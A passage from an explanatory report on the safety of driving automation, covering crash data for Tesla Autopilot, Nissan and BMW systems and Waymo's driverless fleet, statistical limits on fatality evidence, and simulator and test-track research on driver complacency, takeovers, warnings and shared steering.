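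Some crashes appear more than once in NHTSA's data. For example, General Motors and Cruise both filed reports on each Cruise crash. Teoh and colleagues removed the duplicates from three and a half years of reports on Level 4 vehicles, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have also mislabelled partial automation as an automated driving system, and vice versa.

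### Why a count needs miles

Teoh and colleagues counted 16 crashes serious enough for a police report among Waymo's driverless cars in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But the cars drove 9.1 million miles in 2023 and 40.0 million in 2024, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. This fall could be due to chance, because the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes.

The Order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that without such figures nobody can know how often other companies' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes for driverless Cruise cars and 64 for Waymo, but these counts do not show which company's cars were safer.

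Researchers also have to use the same unit when they compare automated fleets with human drivers. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo points out that a taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make an average fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

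### 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA's main analysis of Autopilot, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), has no mileage data. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023, in an investigation that covered about 2 million Teslas. They set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the suspected defect. They sorted the other 467 into three groups by what happened.

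| What happened | Crashes | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 | 24% |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet | 145 | 31% |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA thought foreseeable driver misuse had played an apparent role in all 13.

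The agency also tested the cars and compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with high control authority, meaning the system did a lot of the driving. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did enough to make drivers confident in it, but its controls did not keep them attentive or stop them from using it where it worked poorly. Either feature might be tolerable alone, because drivers have constant reasons to pay attention when a system does little, and strict monitoring could compensate when it does a lot.

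More than half of the 467 crashes were not of the first type, so a better attention camera would probably not be enough. In the second group, Autosteer switched off when the driver moved the wheel. A driver who does not notice may still expect the car to follow the next bend. A clearer display could help, and so could steering that stays on during small corrections, as Ford's does. In the third group, drivers were using Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla did not recommend it. Software that did not run in those conditions would address the problem more directly than a warning.

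These 467 crashes cannot show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous, because NHTSA did not estimate how often drivers without it would also have run into stopped cars or slid off wet roads over the same distance. Whether a driver had time to avoid a crash is also a judgement made in hindsight. Still, the pattern appeared in every Tesla model and hardware version, so it is hard to attribute to a few careless owners. Tesla accepted in its December 2023 recall filing that the controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse.

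### Nissan and BMW: the slow-road check

Researchers can test whether partial automation reduces crashes by comparing cars of the same model with and without it. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that analyses insurance claims, did this in 2021 for the Nissan Rogue and a range of BMWs. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) summarises the results and extends the comparison.

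Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, the company's partial automation, made no further difference. On the BMWs, warning and emergency braking reduced these claims by 13%, or by 25% when combined with adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, did not reduce them further.

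Cicchino found that better emergency braking was another likely reason for the BMW result, which seems to favour cruise control. BMWs with adaptive cruise control had emergency braking that used a camera as well as radar. On some models it worked at all speeds, whereas the basic version stopped working above 35 mph.

Insurance claims cover everything from motorway crashes to scrapes in car parks, where partial automation is seldom on. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at crashes that the systems might prevent, in which the study car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. The main comparison covered motorways and similar roads. Manufacturers listed which features each car had, and odometer readings gave an estimate of the distance driven. The analysis adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

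Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with limits of 35 mph or less. The Rogue's lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers rarely use these systems on local roads. If partial automation prevents crashes, the benefit should appear on motorways and be much smaller on slow roads.

The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the matching crash-avoidance feature. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

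| Car and crash type | Where | Crash rate with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | Motorways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | Slow roads | 43% lower | 20% to 59% lower |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | Motorways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | Motorways in the dark | 43% lower | 6% to 65% lower |
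| Rogue, leaving the lane | Slow roads | 31% lower | 7% to 49% lower |
| BMW, leaving the lane | Motorways | 11% lower | 32% lower to 17% higher |

The Rogue's advantage was at least as large on the roads where ProPILOT Assist was mostly off, so something else probably explains much of it. Headlights may explain part of it, because Rogues with the system generally had better ones and the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

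The slow-road check is open to objection because the odometer readings do not show which roads a car used. If people who bought ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they spent less time there, and the study would understate any benefit on motorways. That could explain some of the pattern, though not why it was strongest at night.

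The BMW result also does not prove that the system had no effect, because nobody knew how often drivers switched it on. In a separate trial of Volvo's system, drivers used it for between 8% and 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. If a system halved the crash rate whenever it was on, but drivers used it for only a fifth of their motorway miles, cars with the system would have 10% fewer motorway crashes. The BMW data are compatible with a reduction of that size, and also with a small increase.

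The maximum benefit is also small. Only about 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles there, a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. Another study that Cicchino cites also found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise.

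Emergency braking did much better than partial automation. On motorways, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking, but without partial automation or adaptive cruise control, hit the vehicle ahead about half as often as Rogues without emergency braking. Unlike partial automation, emergency braking does not give drivers a reason to stop watching the road.

These early systems checked for hands on the wheel and could be used on any type of road. The results do not support claims that such systems improve safety, but they provide little evidence about cars that track the driver's eyes and keep the driver involved in steering.

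### Tesla's own figures

Tesla promotes Autopilot as making driving safer. It publishes crash rates for miles driven with Autopilot on and for miles driven with only the car's active safety features on. The rate is lower with Autopilot on, but the two rates are not directly comparable, mainly because people use Autopilot most on motorways.

Interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate per mile was less than a third of the rate on other roads. If drivers used an automated system on every interstate and nowhere else, and the system had no effect on safety, its crash rate per mile would still be less than a third of the rate for driving by hand.

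Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the share of driving on freeways. According to Cicchino, this narrowed the gap between the rates with and without Autopilot.

Besides the difference in road type, drivers can take over when traffic becomes difficult, which moves the riskiest miles into the comparison group. A comparison with all US vehicles also sets fairly new cars with emergency braking against many older ones without it.

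Tesla's taxis are even harder to assess. Waymo publishes its mileage by city and lists the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. In its early taxi crash reports, Tesla withheld the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues needed to decide whether a crash was serious.

### Waymo against human drivers

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from two comparisons, one by IIHS and one by Waymo, both of which exclude freeways. The IIHS comparison, by Teoh and colleagues, covers 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in those areas and Atlanta.

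Because companies report far more minor incidents than people do, Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which a slight bump can break. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which made Waymo's record look worse. Of 736 crashes involving all companies' Level 4 vehicles, they judged 22% to be possibly reportable.

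They then compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate against human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another car hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
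| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

Waymo's rate in the third row is probably below the human rate. It should be well above it if Waymo's cars braked so cautiously that others kept running into them. The cyclist figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's longer record is more informative and includes nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

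The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about the same, although that result is based on two crashes.

Waymo measures injuries and airbag deployments instead of police-reportable crashes. Over its 271.3 million miles, it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark. Its rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes were both 82% lower than the benchmark. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes, and 85% to 99% for serious ones. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the benchmark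 is correct.

Waymo had 15 injury crashes at junctions instead of an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. The smallest percentage reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether another vehicle hits it from behind.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo builds its benchmark from police reports and adjusts it twice. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

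The area a human benchmark covers can matter more than the allowance for unreported injuries, as San Francisco shows. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area including Oakland, found a human rate of 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same allowance for unreported injuries. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark but only about 64% below the adjusted regional rate. This comparison is rough because the periods and some definitions differ. Waymo has good reason to weight its benchmark towards the streets it uses, since the regional average probably understates the human crash rate in central San Francisco. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

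Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can be injured when one crashes. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. But empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes.

Empty miles affect how much passengers and cities benefit. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If that held everywhere, each passenger mile would require about two miles of driving. Waymo's injury rate per passenger mile would then be about double its rate per mile driven, which is still about 64% below the benchmark. Human taxis also drive empty miles, though private cars mostly do not.

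Critics also object to using the average human driver as the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low", because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car "safe". The average is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when automated taxis replace ordinary driving, but a city deciding whether Waymo drives carefully enough near a school needs a stricter standard.

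Newer cars crash less than older ones, which could make Waymo's modern fleet look safer in comparisons with human-driven cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested this using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Its injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

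Waymo was involved in that study. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its researchers still relied on the company's mileage data and crash reports. Companies can leave important facts out of such reports, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA. But a company would still struggle to sustain a false improvement of this size, because police, insurers and injured people have their own records of serious crashes.

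Both comparisons leave out some harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also exclude vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo car stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it, Waymo's crash rate would not change. The comparisons also exclude incidents that are not crashes, such as blocking a fire engine.

### How many miles to rule out more deaths

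Neither comparison shows whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Deaths are so rare that a record without any can be very weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in N miles is e^(−rN). To find the 95% upper limit, look for the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N.

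Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is therefore 3 divided by 50 million, or 6 per 100 million miles. In the same urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record was compatible with a rate almost three times that of human drivers, but also with one far lower. Average human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

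Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash (3 divided by 2.2 per 100 million) to bring the upper limit down to the human rate. With the national death rate of a little over one per 100 million miles as the benchmark, the distance would be somewhat under 300 million miles. That rate is less suitable here because it includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

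Even a fleet with half the human rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash. After one fatal crash, the distance required rises to about 215 million miles.

Human drivers would have been in roughly six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. On these figures, one or no fatal crashes would be convincing evidence of a lower rate, but two would not. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and includes them in its figures for serious injuries. Tesla is much further from having enough mileage. Kothari reported that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, and even if none of those miles involved a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles.

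The formula also assumes that the risk stays the same, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new places. Waymo's miles on city streets could not have shown how its cars would deal with construction zones on freeways, where California later stopped them from driving.

### What the contrast means for the driver

Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, while nobody has shown that partial automation prevents more crashes than emergency braking alone. This difference does not prove that removing the driver makes a car safer, even though people are poor at supervising automation.

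But the two sets of studies differ in many other ways. The Nissans and BMWs were on motorways, and Waymo's cars were on city streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars carry lidar and detailed maps, while the Nissans and BMWs had the sensors of ordinary cars from the 2010s. One company maintains Waymo's fleet and decides where and when it runs, while private owners decide these things themselves.

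The studies also used different baselines. Cicchino tested whether partial automation improved cars that already had good safety features, whereas Waymo's cars were compared with the average driver in the average car. Partial automation might also look good against that easier baseline, because the cars that have it are newer and usually have automatic emergency braking.

Waymo's crash rate is the result of both its software and the remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance. The figures show that one company's cars can be much safer than average human driving without a supervisor on board, at least on the streets where they have operated so far, but they do not show that another company would get the same result by removing the steering wheels from its cars.

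A fairer test of human supervision would compare the same cars and software on the same streets, with and without a person at the wheel. Waymo has operated both ways, and 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes up to the end of 2024 happened with a human supervisor. But the company publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the crash rate with a supervisor.

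## Experiments in simulators and on test tracks

In a simulator or on a test track, researchers can give every driver the same car, road and hazard, and change one design feature at a time. This removes many of the differences between owners, roads and fleets that make crash rates hard to compare. But researchers cannot let volunteers have serious crashes, so most experiments use a surrogate measure in place of crashes, such as reaction time or time spent looking away from the road.

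### Why people stop watching

The first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance came from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

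After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at catching malfunctions that the automation missed if its reliability had stayed constant. People seem to stop checking a system that always behaves the same way. No car maker could deliberately vary how often its software fails, but short periods of manual driving, like those Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, might also break up the routine.

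Participants caught failures very well when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the automation was. A driver with no phone or screen might therefore supervise a car better than the vigilance research Bainbridge cited would suggest. But drivers using partial automation tend to find something else to look at. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared partial automation with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. The table gives the results in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

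| Outcome | With partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

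The null result for workload counts against the idea that partial automation frees drivers to concentrate on hazards. Supervising the car seems to take about as much mental effort as driving it. The result for looking away is the most secure because it is the only one of the three outcomes for which Vasta and Biondi found no signs of publication bias. The simulator result for side tasks comes from only three groups of participants. On real roads, an experimenter usually sat in the car, which may have discouraged people from picking up a phone.

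These findings support monitoring drivers' attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not cure it, so experience is unlikely to be a substitute for monitoring. The Uber operator in the Tempe crash, for example, had completed her route 73 times.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and still hit it

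In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether inattention is the whole problem, in which case a good enough eye tracker would solve it. They ran the experiment on a test track with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. The XC90 steered and kept its distance almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved and revealed either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about 3 seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object on a bend, 14 seconds before reaching it.

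The researchers ran three experiments, adding more safeguards each time.

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short request to supervise, with hands off the wheel | None | The car braked by itself. Six drivers steered away |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look at the road | 5 hit the bag |
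| 3 | 60 | A 30-minute lesson with videos | To look at the road, and for half the drivers also to hold the wheel | 16 hit the car or the bag |

In the first experiment, only one driver steered before the car began to brake. More than a third of the drivers had looked away for over 8 seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the hazard appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the object, so the driver had to act. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed. In the second experiment, all five drivers who hit the bag had their eyes on the road throughout the last 5 seconds. One said afterwards that they had been about to steer but had expected the car to do it.

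Some drivers in the third experiment crashed even though they had learned in the lesson that the car did not detect obstacles in the road. Nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, seven of them with their hands on it at the time, compared with seven of the 30 drivers who got no reminders. Because the groups were small, the reminders could have had a useful effect that the experiment missed. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower with reminders to one 29 points higher.

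Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the hazard but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some of those who crashed may have been justifying their own inaction.

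A camera that tracks the eyes cannot distinguish a driver who is about to brake from one who is waiting for the car to brake. Monitoring can therefore remove looking away as a cause of crashes, but not the expectation that the car will brake. It is still worth having, because in the third experiment 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of the others.

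The result also weakens the case for the requirement to engage the driver, at least as a rule about holding the wheel. The car was steering while these drivers held the wheel, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they had done part of the steering.

None of the drivers faced the hazard while driving manually, so some of them might have hit it then too. A simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with partial automation. It showed no consistent difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but with partial automation they braked or steered later, which left less time before a collision. Most of the delay came after the driver had seen the hazard, which fits Victor and colleagues' explanation.

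### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover research concerns Level 3, where the car asks the driver to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

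Much of this range depends on what the driver was doing and how the request reached them. The table compares conditions within the same studies. Asterisks mark results from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available instead of short | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert* | 1.19 seconds slower |
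| Other traffic present* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Visual side task with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers resume control more slowly when they have plenty of time, so a slow takeover is not always a bad one. The average time from an urgent test therefore does not show how long a driver would choose to take. Drivers improved at their second attempt, which supports Bainbridge's case for regular practice.

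The evidence most clearly supports designing cars so that drivers don't hold a device. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance* also found longer takeover times after activities that occupied the hands or blocked the view of the road. Finer distinctions between side tasks have less support, since most of the factors in another meta-analysis, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), had no significant effect. A car maker could let Level 3 users watch films only on the car's own screen, which leaves their hands free and which the car can switch off when they need to take over.

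The time a driver needs is only part of what a car must provide. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and split the time between the request and the system's limit into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left, after starting to steer or brake, to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 250 metres in the total of 8.65 seconds.

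Many studies give a distracted driver 7 seconds to take over, but some research in the review suggests that this is too short. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. More time is not always better, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need, from signs such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free, and add a buffer. Driver monitoring would then help time the requests as well as catch misbehaviour.

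In *Highly automated driving*, the main predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover was working memory, which a camera cannot measure. Hand-eye coordination and driving experience were weaker predictors.

Whether a person can intervene depends on how early the car detects its limit. A car can announce the end of a mapped motorway minutes in advance, but it often cannot give that much warning of a stopped vehicle. At the Ford's speed, the stationary cars in Philadelphia came into view about 5 seconds ahead, too late for a 7-second takeover request even with perfect sensors. The takeover research supports keeping a person able to intervene when the limit is foreseeable and otherwise supports Bainbridge's automatic response.

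### Telling drivers what the car cannot do

More than a quarter of the drivers in Victor and colleagues' third experiment crashed, although they had received more instruction than most car buyers are likely to get. Most had attended the lesson between one day and two weeks before the drive, and a few had attended it on the same day. The researchers suggest that drivers then formed a different impression from the car's half hour of faultless driving.

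In the second experiment, even a visible mistake by the car did not prompt every driver to intervene. After about 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car returned by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit the bag. The drift could have taught some drivers that the car would recover without help. Bainbridge's rule that automation should fail obviously may therefore need an addition, that the driver must also see that the car will not recover by itself.

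Knowledge of the automation's limits seems to help drivers more when they can see a limit coming. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked before these failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. Because all 16 had the training, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from it, and untrained drivers might also become more careful when they see an unusual road ahead.

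Fridman's display of the software's flaws could also let drivers predict hidden failures, such as a camera being blinded by low sun. The display would have to change early enough for the driver to act, and design guidelines are often vague about this. In *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility*, Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan criticise guidelines that call for "sufficient notice" without defining it. Their example of a more precise rule requires a car to show, within 0.5 seconds of losing the lane markings, that its lane-keeping has gone into standby.

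A display that meets this rule could still fail drivers if the software misses an object without detecting the error, as in the silent failures in some simulator tests, or if a driver who trusts the car sees the warning but waits to respond. The experiments weaken the claim that general instructions make supervision safe. They count less against signals that warn of a specific limit just before the driver reaches it.

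### When to warn

A warning schedule sets how long a driver may look away, what happens next and what the driver must do to clear the warning. Victor and colleagues' second experiment used a fairly strict one:

1. A message appeared after a single look away of 3.4 seconds, or if the driver had looked mostly away from the road over a 12-second period.
2. A more urgent message, with gentle braking, followed after a single look away of 7 seconds, after 3 seconds with the eyes closed, or if the driver ignored the first message.
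3. The driver could clear the message by looking at the road for at least 2 seconds.

A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the messages, so the test did not depend on the quality of an eye tracker. This schedule would have been harder to satisfy with brief glances than Ford's, which has a 0.2-second reset.

For the typical driver, the proportion of looks away that lasted more than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% in the first experiment to 7.0%. Nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds. But drivers looked away more often, on average 664 times an hour instead of 566, and the share of time they spent looking at the road rose only from 79% to 82%. Some of the improvement therefore came from drivers breaking long looks into shorter ones. The drivers also had fuller instructions than those in the first experiment, so the reminders may not have caused all of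 the improvement.

Hentati and colleagues cite research in which warnings through several senses at once shortened reaction times, although drivers found them less comfortable. More frequent staged reminders also brought measurable gains but could reduce trust and satisfaction. Given Victor and colleagues' result, slightly lower trust in the car could be a benefit, even though designers usually consider it a drawback. That benefit would depend on drivers still believing the warnings and not looking for ways to silence them.

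This work supports monitoring attention as a way to change where drivers look. It gives much less reason to expect crashes to fall in proportion, because five of the 16 drivers on this schedule still hit the bag.

### Sharing the steering

In shared steering, the driver and the car both apply force to the wheel, so the driver can feel how the car is steering. The alternative is traded control, in which the automation stops steering entirely once the driver steers firmly enough.

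*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared the two control modes in a simulator with 24 drivers, who each completed four drives in each mode. They drove along a country road at 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others came towards them. On every automated drive, the software behaved as if it had not detected a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning. In traded control, a force of more than 0.2 newton metres on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation returned once the force had stayed below that level for more than a second.

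The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. They liked gentle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go and disliked a wheel that resisted them. If the software fails to detect a motorcyclist, the wheel resists the driver just when the driver most needs to turn it. Weakening the car's steering force makes correction easier, but the car then holds its lane less well.

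The Japanese steering supplier JTEKT has tried weakening lane-keeping to discourage driver misuse. In *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura argue that a car that holds the centre of the lane too well encourages misplaced trust. Their system stops steering when the car is well centred and the driver applies no force. It helps only when the driver steers, much as power steering does. To change lanes, the driver has to push through some resistance before the car starts to guide the movement.

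Six drivers tried it on a kilometre of straight road at 50 km/h. Fuchs and colleagues measured engagement as the power that the driver put into the wheel:

P = T × ω

Here T is the turning force from the driver and ω is the wheel's turning speed. Power is positive when the driver moves the wheel and negative when the wheel moves the driver's arms. Drivers used more power with the new system than with conventional lane centring, but less than in manual driving. The car's accuracy in the lane was also between the two.

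That is a weak test of engagement, because the system works only when the driver steers and so would raise steering power even if the driver's mind was elsewhere. The participants were also told to keep their hands on the wheel, and no hazard appeared. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that such a system could make driver monitoring unnecessary, but seven of Victor and colleagues' drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel. Steering to stay in lane may keep a driver more involved than just holding the wheel, but it does not guarantee that the driver will brake for an obstacle such as a rubbish bag.

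Some evidence suggests that shared steering changes drivers' expectations, which Victor and colleagues identified as the problem. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers who are used to a system that switches off when they steer are less willing to steer in difficult situations. Research on shared steering supports the requirement to engage the driver more than the tests of hands-on-wheel reminders do, but its support comes from data on steering effort and drivers' opinions. A stronger test would repeat the 30-minute drive and the sudden obstacle in a car with shared steering.

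### Signals to pedestrians

One proposed way to help pedestrians is an external display, such as a light or message that shows whether the car will stop. Hentati and colleagues describe CERTAIN, a European research project that has an external display as one of its three test cases and sets pass and fail criteria for it.

Such a display can mislead even when it works as designed. A green light might mean that the pedestrian can go or that the car is about to go. Hentati and colleagues cite research in which people from Eastern and Western countries differed in how they understood warning colours and symbols and how urgent they thought the warnings were. A clear message from one car can also endanger a pedestrian who assumes it applies to the next lane, where another car is not stopping.

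Expectation mismatch is a risk here too, because a pedestrian who has seen the display's signal work many times may stop checking whether the car is slowing down. An experiment that measures only how quickly people cross in front of a car that stops will therefore overstate the display's benefit. The experiment also needs trials in which the signal is wrong, to count how many people step out anyway. The requirement to design for people outside the car is about injuries, so a faster crossing time would not be enough to meet it.

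### How far the results carry over to the road

Takeover time is a convenient but incomplete measure of safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that their meta-analysis covered how fast drivers took over, not how well. It also used averages, which obscure the unusually slow drivers involved in collisions. Takeover times also exclude drivers who never respond.

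Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used real cars, and Liang and colleagues warn that results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

Short sessions can miss the problem they are meant to study. Complacency took about 20 minutes to appear in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. In *Adaptive automation*, a study of software that takes over when the driver looks away, each drive lasted 350 seconds on a road with no other traffic or hazards. The shared steering drives with the motorcyclists each lasted less than two minutes.

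Those drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive. In everyday use, drivers may go months without a failure. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that people take over a second faster after even one earlier takeover in the same experiment.

Drivers could steer but not brake in the motorcyclist test and in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020), another simulator study of shared steering, with 48 participants. This restriction isolates the effect of the steering but removes the response that many drivers would try first.

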